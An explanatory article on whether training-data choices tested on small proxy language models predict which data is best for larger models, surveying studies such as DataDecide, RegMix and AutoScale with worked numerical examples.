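# When small-model findings about training data reverse in larger language models

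## How training data is tested on small models

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The choice of that writing strongly affects what the model knows and how it behaves. Developers cannot yet calculate from theory what a given change to the data will do, so they try it on a small model, which is cheap to train, and act on the result when they train a much larger one. This works only if the data that helps a small model also helps a large one. Researchers have found cases where it does not, including some where the worst data for small models was the best for larger ones.

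### The stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model starts with random values for its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and processes passages of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At each position in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

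After pretraining, midtraining continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more selective set of text, often rich in code, mathematics and instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Post-training turns the resulting base model, which can only continue text, into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations. Many developers then train on pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

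The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 100 billion of long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training took about nine more. Developers also divide the stages differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence midtrained its largest model on 1.9 trillion tokens and included records of agents at work in that stage instead of saving them for post-training.

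### Data recipes and how developers change them

A data recipe is the full set of sources, filters, proportions and order chosen for a training run. A data intervention is a deliberate change to what the model trains on, and most interventions are one of four kinds.

Some filters remove documents using a simple rule. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested one that keeps a web page only if it contains at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of". On the paper's sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, that rule kept about half the text. A full modern pipeline, which also removes duplicates and scores each page for quality, kept 2.1%.

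Mixing changes how often training draws on each source. A mixture is a list of weights, one per source, that add up to 1. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates static mixtures, which stay fixed throughout a run, from dynamic ones, which change during training.

A developer can also add documents that were not in the original pool. Other language models now write many of these documents. The K2 Team, for example, produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text. The remaining kind of intervention is to reorder the documents, and an order from easy to hard is called a curriculum.

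In practice, changing one property of the training data can also change another. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, split a public text collection into pieces of 2,048 tokens and sorted them by how common their words were. This moved much of the code to the start of training and much of the web text to the end, so changing the order also changed the mixture at every point in training. Similarly, if a developer filters a pool down to 2.1% of its original size and trains for the same number of tokens, training uses each remaining document almost fifty times as often. Any comparison with the unfiltered pool then measures the effect of repetition as well as quality.

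### Proxy models and the measures that grade them

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it needs. This is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, needed about 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,800 times as much.

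At that price, nobody trains twenty full-size models to compare twenty recipes. Instead, developers train a small model, called a proxy model, on each recipe and use its result to predict how the recipe will do in the target model, the large one they want to build. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely do this, then hand the winning dataset to a separate team, which tunes the settings of the large run. As Chen and colleagues explain, this method assumes that recipes rank in roughly the same order in both models. The cost of the small runs still adds up, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that developers now spend more on experiments than on the final training run.

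The usual measure is loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text held back from training, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.00 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2.20 means about 1 in 9. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, guessing at random from the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8.

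Loss is convenient because it improves smoothly even in tiny models, while benchmark scores often do not. Small models perform no better than chance on some tasks, so Ettinger and colleagues had to build a special evaluation suite for Olmo 3. But loss is a less reliable guide when the training data changes. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds when the data stays the same. A new data recipe can lower the loss on some reference text without improving the skill the developer cares about, so careful comparisons report benchmarks too.

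Suppose a developer has three recipes and, unusually, can afford to train both a small and a large model on each.

| Recipe | Loss, small model | Loss, large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| B | 3.10 | 2.20 |
| C | 3.30 | 2.40 |

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) grades small experiments by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of data recipes for which the small experiment correctly predicts the better recipe at the target scale. Suppose recipe A performs best in small models, followed by B and then C, while in large models B performs best, followed by A and then C. The small-model ranking is correct for the two pairs that include C but wrong for A and B, so decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

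Rank correlation compares the two full orderings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a recipe's two ranks and n is the number of recipes. For example, if A moves from rank 1 to 2, B moves from 2 to 1, and C stays third, the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues use this measure for 23 recipes, which make 253 pairs.

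Neither number shows where in the ranking the mistake is. In the example it is at the top, so a developer who wants the best recipe wrongly picks A. If B and C had changed places instead, both scores would have been the same, but the developer would have chosen correctly.

### A crossover in numbers

The disagreement over A and B can arise without bad luck or sloppy measurement. Loss tends to fall towards a floor as scale increases. The standard formula, which Lourie and colleagues also use, is the sum of that floor, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as tokens increase. If a developer always divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula reduces to the floor plus a single term that shrinks as a power of compute.

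Let x be compute relative to the small run, and let the two recipes follow these curves:

- Recipe A: loss = 2.00 + 1.00 × x^(−0.3)
- Recipe B: loss = 1.90 + 1.20 × x^(−0.3)

Recipe B has the lower loss floor, but small models trained on it start further above that floor. B might be a broad, lightly filtered recipe with more useful information but also more noise.

| Compute x | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lead of A |
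|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.98 | 6.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4.29 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.20 | −0.05 |

The curves meet at the crossover, where 0.20 × x^(−0.3) equals 0.10 and x = 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. A developer who trains only at x = 1 finds A ahead by 0.10. Repeating the experiment with new random starting values will confirm the lead, because the lead is real. But the developer can't tell from a ranking at one scale how steeply either curve falls, and so can't predict that the order will change.

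Runs at several scales can reveal a coming reversal. Between x = 0.01 and x = 1, recipe A's lead shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.10, a warning that the other recipe may overtake it. Each recipe's curve has three unknowns (floor, coefficient and exponent), so three exact measurements per recipe are enough to draw both curves and find where they cross before paying for a large run.

Measurements are never exact, and small errors in a fitted curve grow as it extends beyond the data. If the fitted floor of B is 1.95 instead of 1.90 and its coefficient is 1.15, the curve still passes through 3.10 at x = 1, but the predicted crossover moves from about 10 to about 39. If the floor is 2.00 and the coefficient is 1.10, the curves never cross.

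The K2 Team compared three mixtures, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in instruction-style data. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture did best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, and the web-heavy mixture did worst, at 36.6. The team also trained 33 small models on each mixture, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 59 billion tokens, fitted loss curves to them, and converted the predicted losses into predicted benchmark scores. For a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the predicted score was higher for the web-heavy mixture (57.4) than for the instruction-heavy one (55.1). The team followed this prediction and trained all its production models on descendants of the web-heavy mixture, so they don't test whether the order really reverses. The prediction is also a large extrapolation, since the target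 model has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest small model and about 340 times as many training tokens as the longest small run.

### Four ways a small result can fail to carry over

The data recipe that wins in a small model loses in a large one if the ranking crosses over at a size between the two. Mohri and colleagues measured such a reversal by comparing a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, training for many passes over the data. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of ever matching those trained on four of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five, given enough passes. Repeating a test at the same small size can't reveal such a reversal, so the developer has to find the crossover, either by fitting curves across several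 sizes or by testing closer to the target size.

An optimum shift is a milder problem, in which the intervention remains useful but its best setting changes with scale. In a study from Apple, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), results from over 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP suggested that the best filter loosens steadily, from keeping the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP to keeping the top 30% at 10^23, an extrapolation beyond the largest run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a similar shift in mixing. The best share of specialised music text fell from 10% early in training to 5%, and then to 2% after 240 billion tokens, because larger shares led to overfitting. It is sensible to keep the intervention and retune it for the target model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) disputes that filters shift so regularly. It found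 no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise, and attributes the disagreement to extrapolation.

Some effects disappear as models get larger. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted training text by the variety of its verbs and trained for 300 billion tokens, accuracy on one grammar test rose by about 9 percentage points on average across models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Nearly all of that gain came from the smaller models, and at 410 million there was no benefit. Here a developer should track the size of the effect at each scale, since the decline would not show in a list of winners, and drop the intervention if it takes any extra resources to keep. Other curricula may still help at larger sizes. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports gains from different orderings at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, though in shorter runs of 20 to 100 billion tokens.

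Tests on small models can also miss effects that appear only at scale. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters for 32 billion tokens. Models below a critical size memorised almost none of the facts, while above that size accuracy climbed quickly past 60%. Longer training did not help the small models. When biographies made up a fifth of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 passes over each one. Gu and colleagues explain that a model's limited capacity goes to whatever lowers the loss most, which for a small model is ordinary web text. A null result in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the data has no effect in a larger one. Developers need to test above the critical size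 or estimate where it lies. They can estimate it because, as Gu and colleagues found, the share of biographies needed for memorisation follows a power law in model size.

### Why this bears on safety

Safety researchers want to use the same interventions to make models less dangerous. They propose to filter out text that would help someone build a weapon, or to add documents in which AI systems behave well, an approach called alignment pretraining. Because of cost, they mostly test these ideas on models far less capable than the best current ones. If a safety measure's effect vanishes with scale, a developer will be relying on protection that is not there, whereas a poor choice of web filter wastes compute. Scale could also create a hazard if a few dangerous documents slip past a filter and only the large model has the capacity to memorise them. But scale can also make a safety measure more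 effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, with added compute, models trained on filtered data improve more slowly on the filtered subject than models trained on unfiltered data, so the gap between them widens.

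## The view that small runs usually choose the right data

Supporters of small-scale testing accept that reversals happen but regard them as uncommon. When one data recipe is clearly better than another in small models, they expect it to be better in large ones too, though they don't require small models to predict the large model's score. They accept some mistakes, particularly between recipes of nearly equal quality, and the winner of the small runs doesn't have to be the best recipe possible. A developer who can't afford twenty large runs would otherwise choose data by intuition, so small runs are worth their cost if they lead to better choices.

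### A direct test with 25 recipes

For years the evidence for this view was indirect. Developers chose a data recipe with small runs, trained one large model on it and reported that the model was good, so they never learned how the rejected recipes would have performed at that size. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to answer that question by training the larger models on every candidate recipe.

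The study compared 25 data recipes. Some were well-known public text collections, such as C4 and Dolma. Others were variants of these, made by removing code or Reddit from Dolma, blending two collections in different proportions, or filtering web text to keep only the top 3%, 10% or 20% by a quality score. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. A seed sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. The whole project produced 1,050 models and used about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

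Magnusson and colleagues planned about 100 training tokens per parameter for every model size, from 0.4 billion tokens for the smallest models to 100 billion for the largest. They set the learning rate for each size by a formula. This choice matters because Wang and colleagues found that a proxy's ranking of recipes can change with its learning rate. To save compute, Magnusson's team stopped some of the repeat runs below 1 billion parameters early, but they completed all three runs of each recipe at 1 billion. They judged which recipe in a pair was better by accuracy at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three runs and ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

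The simplest way to predict this result is to train a model of the same small size on each recipe and assume the ranking will hold. A run at 150 million parameters uses about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion. The ranking at 150 million agreed with the ranking at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs of recipes.

Twenty-five recipes make 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, so the small runs agreed with the large runs on roughly 240 and disagreed on about 60. Random guessing would agree on about 150. Some of the 60 disagreements are probably due to noise in the large runs, since accuracy at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some recipes.

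The 80% figure doesn't measure how good the final choice is. If the errors were spread evenly across the ranking, the recipe ranked first at 150 million parameters would do worse than about five of the other 24 at 1 billion, making it sixth best. But with the same 60 errors, the small runs could also rank the best recipe first, or even last, since ranking it last takes only 24 errors. Wang and colleagues therefore use a second measure, top-k regret. Suppose a developer trains full-size models on the k recipes that did best in small runs and keeps the best model. The regret is the gap in performance between that model and the best one that any of the recipes would have produced. Testing several recipes at full size is expensive, but it protects against mistakes near the top of the small-run ranking.

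### Why ranking works although the curves cross

Unlike a ranking at one size, curves fitted across several sizes should be able to predict a crossover, so Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of fitting them. For each recipe, their standard method first fits the same kind of loss curve as in the previous section's example. It then fits an S-shaped curve that converts loss into benchmark accuracy, and uses the two curves to predict accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

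None of the eight methods made better decisions than ranking recipes at a single size with the same compute, probably because their predictions were too imprecise. Even when fitted to all 13 smaller sizes, the standard method's predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, and two good recipes can easily differ by less than that. The errors evidently also vary enough between recipes to affect the decisions, since an error that was the same for every recipe would not change their ranking.

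Magnusson and colleagues also report that the performance trends of their recipes cross frequently, although they found it hard to separate true crossings from noise. Many of the crossings may occur below the size of the small model, which would make them compatible with the 80% figure. For example, if two recipes swap ranks at 20 million parameters, a developer who tests at 150 million will already see the new order.

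Recipes that change places also tend to perform similarly, so choosing the wrong one often does little harm. In the invented example in the previous section, the developer who picks recipe A ends up with a loss only 0.05 higher at 100 times the compute of the small run, though the gap grows towards 0.10 with scale. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on choosing fine-tuning data, has a real example. The top two recipes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters changed places at 7 billion, but their scores at the larger size were 51.92 and 51.90. The recipe in third place at 1.5 billion parameters did worse, falling to fifth at 7 billion, 2.7 points behind the winner.

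### Better measurements for very small models

How small a proxy can be depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could rank recipes with 100,000 times less compute than the target needed. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, required far more compute. SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only proxies that predicted better than chance were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

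Two properties of a benchmark explain much of how well it ranks data recipes: how much its scores vary between seeds, and how widely they differ between recipes. MMLU's exam questions rank recipes well because their scores vary little between seeds, and ARC Easy does so because its scores differ widely between recipes.

Changing the metric can improve both properties. Accuracy gives credit only when the correct answer has the highest probability. If better data raises that answer's probability from 5% to 10%, a small model's accuracy may not change. Magnusson and colleagues therefore scored small models by the average probability they gave to the correct answer, and used this to predict the accuracy of the large ones. With 0.01% of the target model's compute, this method ranked more than 80% of dataset pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks. On the programming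 benchmarks, small models' accuracy had been almost useless for choosing data.

However, predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance with either metric. Plain accuracy also tended to predict better when proxies used more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

Small-model results can be misleading, particularly in mathematics. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, drifted down as it trained on more data. Larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. A developer who judged the data by the small model's accuracy would have concluded that more of it was harmful.

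In Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, a frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model is scored on how much probability it gives to each next token of that reasoning, with more weight on tokens the frontier model was confident about, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. On the 25 DataDecide recipes, small models with fewer than 100 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, using at least 100 times less compute than the best earlier metric needed. That test, however, used one science benchmark and one common-sense benchmark, because harder ones are too noisy even at the target size of 1.2 billion parameters.

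In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this idea by computing 80 statistics from a small model's predictions on worked solutions. The best one for choosing data measures how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable, with more weight given to common tokens. Using models with 4 million parameters and about 1/100,000 of the target's compute, it put more than 85% of the 300 DataDecide pairs in the right order. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they picked the best of the 80 statistics after seeing the results. They also say they have not shown that the method can choose pretraining data for hard reasoning tasks.

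### Losses in small and large models

Decision accuracy doesn't reflect how large a win is. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) looked at the losses themselves. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books. Selection algorithms produced the other four, including one made of the text expected to harm performance most.

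They then measured each model's loss on six sets of test text and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss also did so for the 760-million-parameter model. The losses of 57-million-parameter models, which take 175 times less compute, were generally highly correlated with those of the larger model. For 40-million-parameter models, which take 370 times less compute, the correlation remained high on four of the six test sets but was weaker on SQuAD, a reading test, and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

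A small model could be a useful proxy even when it couldn't do the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models were no more accurate than random guessing, yet their losses still correlated highly with the large model's. This agrees with the DataDecide result on answer probabilities. Better data raises the probability of the correct answer well before the model ranks that answer first.

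The ten datasets were very different from one another, which makes them easier to rank than, say, datasets made with two settings of the same filter. Khaddaj and colleagues also tried a finer task, in which proxies helped choose individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. These examples were always much better than a random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute was down to a quarter of the target's. A proxy large enough to compare whole sources may therefore be too small to choose between documents.

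### Searching for the best mixture

There are infinitely many possible data mixtures, because the weights can vary continuously. An influential early method, DoReMi (2023), searched for good weights with a single small proxy model. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DoReMi compares the proxy's loss on each source with a reference model's loss and gives more weight to the sources where the proxy's loss is higher by the largest margin. It adjusts the weights throughout the proxy's training, then uses their average as the fixed mixture for the large model.

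Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the single long run with many short ones:

1. Train 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources and for 1 billion tokens.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from the weights of its mixture.
3. Use the regression to score a huge number of untested mixtures, which takes seconds.
4. Average the 100 best mixtures and train the large model on the result.

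All 512 runs together took about 2% as much compute as training one model with 1 billion parameters. The method assumes what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, meaning that if one mixture is better than another, it is better at every model size and for every number of training tokens. If this holds, a developer does not need to know how quickly the loss falls with scale.

To test the assumption, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters for 25 billion tokens each, on mixtures that the regression had not seen. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97, and the mixture predicted to be best had the lowest loss. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports a simulation based on the same data in which about 350 proxies with carefully chosen mixtures predicted the order as well as the original 512.

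The test that produced the 0.97 correlation was probably easy, because Liu and colleagues deliberately sampled mixtures across a wide range, including extreme ones, and a very lopsided mixture is easy to tell from a sensible one. The benchmark results are also less striking than the correlation. At 1 billion parameters, the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 over 14 benchmarks, against 45.1 for a mixture chosen by people and 46.8 for one from DoReMi, whose search needed about ten times as much compute. The DoReMi weights were not tuned for this exact set of sources. Training on web text alone, with no search, also averaged 46.8, so guessing that web text was best would have given most of the improvement over the human choice.

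Liu and colleagues later trained models with 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and the RegMix mixture again did better than the human one on most tasks. This result is good evidence that small runs can find a useful mixture for a larger model. It provides little evidence about rank invariance at 7 billion parameters, because comparing two mixtures can't show whether a third would have been better than both.

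Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) reported a result in *Olmix* that at first appeared to contradict the RegMix result. They divided a web collection into 24 topics, trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, and ranked both by their average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks. Proxies with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with the larger models. For proxies with at least 15 million parameters, the correlation was about 0.89.

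Chen and colleagues found the explanation in the RegMix code, where the model described as having 1 million parameters really has closer to 15 million. The two studies therefore agree that proxies of about 15 million parameters can rank mixtures well for a model with 1 billion. They also suggest that rank invariance holds only above some minimum proxy size, and that developers should check that their proxy exceeds it.

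Even above that limit, the best mixture for the proxies was not the best for the target. When Chen and colleagues chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss for 30-million-parameter models, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it did worse than one trained on a compromise between that mixture and the natural proportions of the data. They attribute this to noise in the regression and in the step from small to large models. A search over many mixtures tends to pick those whose predicted loss is too low, so it makes sense to move only part of the way toward the mixture it picks.

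The approach still helped in a later experiment with 64 groups of data, where a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the researchers' best mixture took a third of the training steps to match the final performance of one trained with unweighted sampling. The Allen Institute used the method throughout the development of Olmo 3, including the 32-billion-parameter model, but the published comparisons between rival mixtures used 1-billion-parameter models.

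### Are the targets too small to matter?

Critics can reply that every large model in these tests is small by current standards. The table compares their training compute with that of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which is itself well below the frontier.

| Test | Target model | Target compute (FLOP) | Olmo 3 32B used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues, ten datasets | 760 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 7 × 10^19 | 15,000 times as much |
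| Liu and colleagues, 64 mixtures | 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7,000 times as much |
| Chen and colleagues, web topics | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 1,800 times as much |
| Magnusson and colleagues, 25 recipes | 1.2 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 7 × 10^20 | 1,500 times as much |
| Liu and colleagues, two mixtures | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4 × 10^21 | 250 times as much |

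The best answer to this objection is that developers with larger targets can also train larger proxies, so they don't have to extrapolate from 150 million parameters to the frontier. If each proxy run may use 2% of the final run's compute, as in DataDecide, then a proxy for Olmo 3 32B gets about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 30 times the compute of DataDecide's largest models. On this argument, the ratio between the proxy and the target is what matters, and rankings have held up well at ratios of 50 and 175.

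This is reasonable, but it assumes that a 50-fold jump is equally safe wherever it starts. That assumption would fail if models gained a new ability partway through the jump, as happened in the memorisation experiments of Gu and colleagues. Only results from larger models can test this assumption. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that experiments with proxy models alone can't establish that their results hold at a larger scale.

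Several developers have made accurate predictions about much larger models, but most of these were about how one training run would turn out, which is a different problem from predicting which of two datasets will be better. *Validity Threats* cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted from runs with 1,000 times less compute. It also cites many failed predictions, especially where the training recipe changed. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of the Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters, tested proposed changes at several small scales and could predict the final training loss to within 0.01.

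The same caution applies to the largest test of rBridge. Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the benchmark scores of models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, and rBridge was more accurate than six other metrics. But all the models trained on the same data, and only the amount varied, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They also tested a second dataset at 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and the relationship they had fitted on the first dataset carried over with little error. This is a start, but two datasets are too few to give a meaningful decision accuracy.

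The closest thing to a direct test above 7 billion parameters comes from models that process images as well as text. In *DecoupleMix*, a ByteDance study, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for a good mixture of captions, documents, video and other material using a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 billion tokens per run. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the unchanged mixture. For comparison, they trained another on all the data that had passed their quality filters, sampling each dataset in proportion to its size.

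The mixture from the small runs raised the average score from 61.5 to 62.7 and did better on 13 of 16 benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, its lead had been 1.6 points with 2.5 billion tokens and 1.4 points with 10 billion, so most of the advantage remained after an eightfold increase in model size. The result is encouraging, but the test compares only one tuned mixture with one simple alternative, in models that started from language models already trained on text. Xie and colleagues note that they have not tested the much larger numbers of tokens used in frontier training.

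This record is good enough to act on for ordinary decisions about data. A developer choosing between quite different sources can expect small runs to be right much more often than wrong, and can test a few finalists at a larger size before committing. There is much less evidence about safety. Khaddaj and colleagues begin by asking, among other things, whether removing a data source would make a model more toxic, but all six of their test sets measure general language ability. The other studies rank data by loss or by benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and perception. A data recipe could keep its rank on all of these measures while its effect on honesty or dangerous knowledge changed with scale.

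## The view that the best data changes with scale

Other researchers think that the best training data changes with scale in a consistent direction. In their account, small models and short runs do best on a narrow selection of the cleanest text, while larger models and longer runs do better on more varied text. A developer who copies the best recipe from small runs would therefore tend to filter too strictly. The developer could instead measure how the best recipe changes across several sizes and extrapolate to the target model.

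Proponents of this view reject the assumption that data recipes rank in roughly the same order in small and large models. Chen and colleagues note that developers who rely on this assumption accept some error in return for cheaper experiments. That error can be expected to grow with scale, mainly because larger training runs use up the supply of good data and larger models can learn from text that only hinders small ones.

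### Good data runs out

A strict filter leaves a small dataset, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. Each pass improves the model less than the one before, and eventually training on new, mediocre text helps more than repeating the excellent text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They applied a popular filter to 128 million image-caption pairs, keeping the best-matching 10%. After 128 million training examples, average accuracy on 18 tasks was 7.5% higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered data. After about 450 million, the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

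To explain the crossover, they modelled the error as a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples seen and b is negative. A more negative b means more useful data. For the best tenth of the pairs b was −0.18, and for those ranked between the top 30% and the top 40% it was −0.10. They assumed that b halves after a certain number of repeats. On their fitted values, the best tenth became less useful after its fourth pass than the lower-ranked pairs were on their first. The best filter therefore kept more of the pairs as training went on, moving from the top 10% to the top 20% at about 100 million examples and to the top 30% at about 350 million.

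The models in that comparison were all the same size, so it shows an effect of longer training on a fixed pool, not of model size. It is also unclear how well the numbers apply to text, because CLIP training compares each image-text pair with many others. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover could come later in a bigger pool.

A similar argument applies to mixtures, because some sources stop being useful sooner than others. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each source adds β × N^(−γ) to the loss, where N is the number of tokens drawn from it. In the best mixture, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount, β × γ × N^(−γ−1), since otherwise swapping tokens between sources would reduce the loss further. As the token budget grows, this amount shrinks, and each source's N grows in proportion to the inverse of the amount raised to the power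 1/(γ+1). That power is larger when γ is small, so sources with a small γ gain share.

For example, suppose two sources each make up half of the best mixture, one with γ = 1 and the other with γ = 0.5. When the gain from one more token falls to a tenth of its starting value, the first source should grow by a factor of 10^(1/2), or 3.2, and the second by 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6. The total budget is then 3.9 times as large, and the first source's share drops from 50% to 41%. Another tenfold fall in the gain lowers that share to 32%. Because each step multiplies a source's tokens by the same factor, the best mixtures at two small budgets are enough to calculate the best one at a larger budget.

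Kang and colleagues looked for this shift in a 774-million-parameter model trained on seven sources. At the smallest budgets, starting from 30 million tokens, the best mixtures were mostly standardised text such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. By 1.2 billion tokens, broad web text made up a larger share. They then trained on mixtures tuned for two different budgets and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better.

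| Mixture | Perplexity, 0.3 billion tokens | Perplexity, 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Tuned for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Tuned for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each tuned mixture does best at its own budget, as the theory predicts, but only by about 0.004 in loss both times, a gap small enough that a different random seed might reverse it. Retuning also makes little difference at 1.2 billion tokens, where the mixture tuned for 0.3 billion still delivers about 90% of the retuned mixture's improvement over equal shares.

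Kang and colleagues also used their best mixtures at up to 0.6 billion tokens to calculate mixtures for 3 billion and 10 billion. At 3 billion, the calculated mixture reached an average perplexity of 21.1, against 21.7 for both RegMix and DoReMi. This shows that the mixture was good, but only a comparison with the unchanged 0.6-billion-token mixture would show whether the calculation helped. The team says that the trend doesn't guarantee the best mixture at every scale.

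### Larger models have room for noise

The second reason is that small models have limited capacity. Learning the patterns in useless text takes up some of that capacity, so the text can harm a small model even if everything in it is harmless.

Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. The model can learn at most as many tasks as its rank. If there are more, the best solution is to learn only the strongest ones, and the added error is the sum of the squared strengths of the rest. Suppose there are three tasks with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and the second is junk. A model of rank 2 learns the first task and the junk but not the useful third task, for an added error of 4. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk adds no error.

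Gu and colleagues used the same idea to explain why their small models memorised almost no biographies. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) later turned it into a formula for choosing mixtures. They assume that training divides a model's capacity between kinds of content in whatever way gives the lowest loss on the mixture. As evidence, they trained models of three sizes on a blend of mathematics and general knowledge. The drop in loss from the small model to the large one was 2.4 times the drop from the small model to the medium one for mathematics, and 4.3 times for knowledge. If both subjects kept a constant share of the growing capacity, these ratios should be similar. This assumes that loss falls with capacity at about the same rate in both subjects, which may not be true.

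In simplified form, their law is:

loss = C + sum of K / (s^α × M^β)

Here M is model size, s is the effective share of one kind of content in the mixture, and each kind has its own K, α and β. Since the terms shrink at different rates as M grows, the best mixture depends on model size.

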